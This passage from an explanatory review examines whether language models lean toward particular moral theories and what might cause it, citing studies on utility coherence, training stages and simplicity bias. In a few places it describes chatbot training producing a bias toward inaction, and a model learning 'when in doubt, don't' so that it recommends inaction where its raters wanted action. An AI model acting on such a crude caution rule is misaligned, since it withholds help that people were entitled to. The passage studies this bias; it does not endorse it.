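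Three papers from 2026 partly support Mazeika and colleagues. *AI Revealed Preferences* also found that coherence increases with capability, but it observed what models chose instead of asking what they preferred. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices by seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, though the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that the remaining inconsistencies had a structure that random noise around a single ranking can't explain, even when the prompt and the order of options stayed the same. A model may therefore use several rankings, each coherent, without having one theory that covers everything.

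### What could explain a lean

A model may lean toward a moral theory because of its pretraining text, its fine-tuning, the wording of the question, a bias toward simple rules, or some combination of these. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. But models from different companies also have similar designs and fine-tuning, either of which could make their values alike.

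In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chatbot version strongly favored inaction and the word "no", but the version with only pretraining did not. Neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training in particular caused the two biases, at least in this family of models.

Samway and colleagues compared two later stages of training, first supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimization, which trains it on people's choices between pairs of answers. After the second stage, three models gave more deontological reasons, while the fourth and smallest, Instella 3B, gave more consequentialist ones. All four saved the larger group more often. Later training therefore doesn't always push models toward inaction or away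 from saving more lives, though the car dilemmas gave them no option of doing nothing.

A third comparison, from Ajayi and colleagues, is harder to interpret because they scored the two versions of GLM-4.5 differently. The pretrained version passed 10 percent of the ladder comparisons, and the fine-tuned version passed 79.5 percent without reasoning. They scored the pretrained version by the exact probabilities it gave each answer, so almost any fluctuation counted as a dip. They scored the fine-tuned version by its actual choices, which were often unanimous, and counted ties as passes. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two versions were about equal.

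Even when fine-tuning makes a model's moral judgments lean one way, simplicity bias may help explain which way. For example, raters might reward a chatbot for caution in many risky situations. Several rules would fit their ratings, including a detailed account of when intervening is wrong and the much cruder "when in doubt, don't". A model that favors simple rules might learn the cruder one and recommend inaction when the raters would have wanted action. A developer can also choose a lean deliberately, as Anthropic does by asking for good judgment in its constitution.

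| Explanation | A comparison that would test it | What these studies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One model and one dilemma, with many equivalent wordings | Himmelreich and Huang found large effects |
| Fine-tuning | One model before and after each stage of training | Cheung and colleagues tested one family; Samway and colleagues compared two late stages in four models |
| Pretraining text | The same network and fine-tuning, with different mixes of moral text in pretraining | None |
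| Simplicity bias | The same data, with networks that favor simple functions more or less strongly | None |

Both missing comparisons require training models from scratch, but small models might be enough. Researchers could pretrain several copies of a network on texts that defend welfare-based and rule-based verdicts on the same cases, changing only the proportion of each. If the copies followed the majority, the mix of texts would explain which theory they favored. If they gave rule-based verdicts until welfare-based texts outnumbered the others by three to one, some other factor would be favoring rules. Repeating the experiment with a different activation function, which can weaken a network's simplicity bias, would help show whether that bias was responsible. The texts for each theory would have to be equally long and clear, because a network might otherwise favor a theory whose texts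 were longer or clearer.
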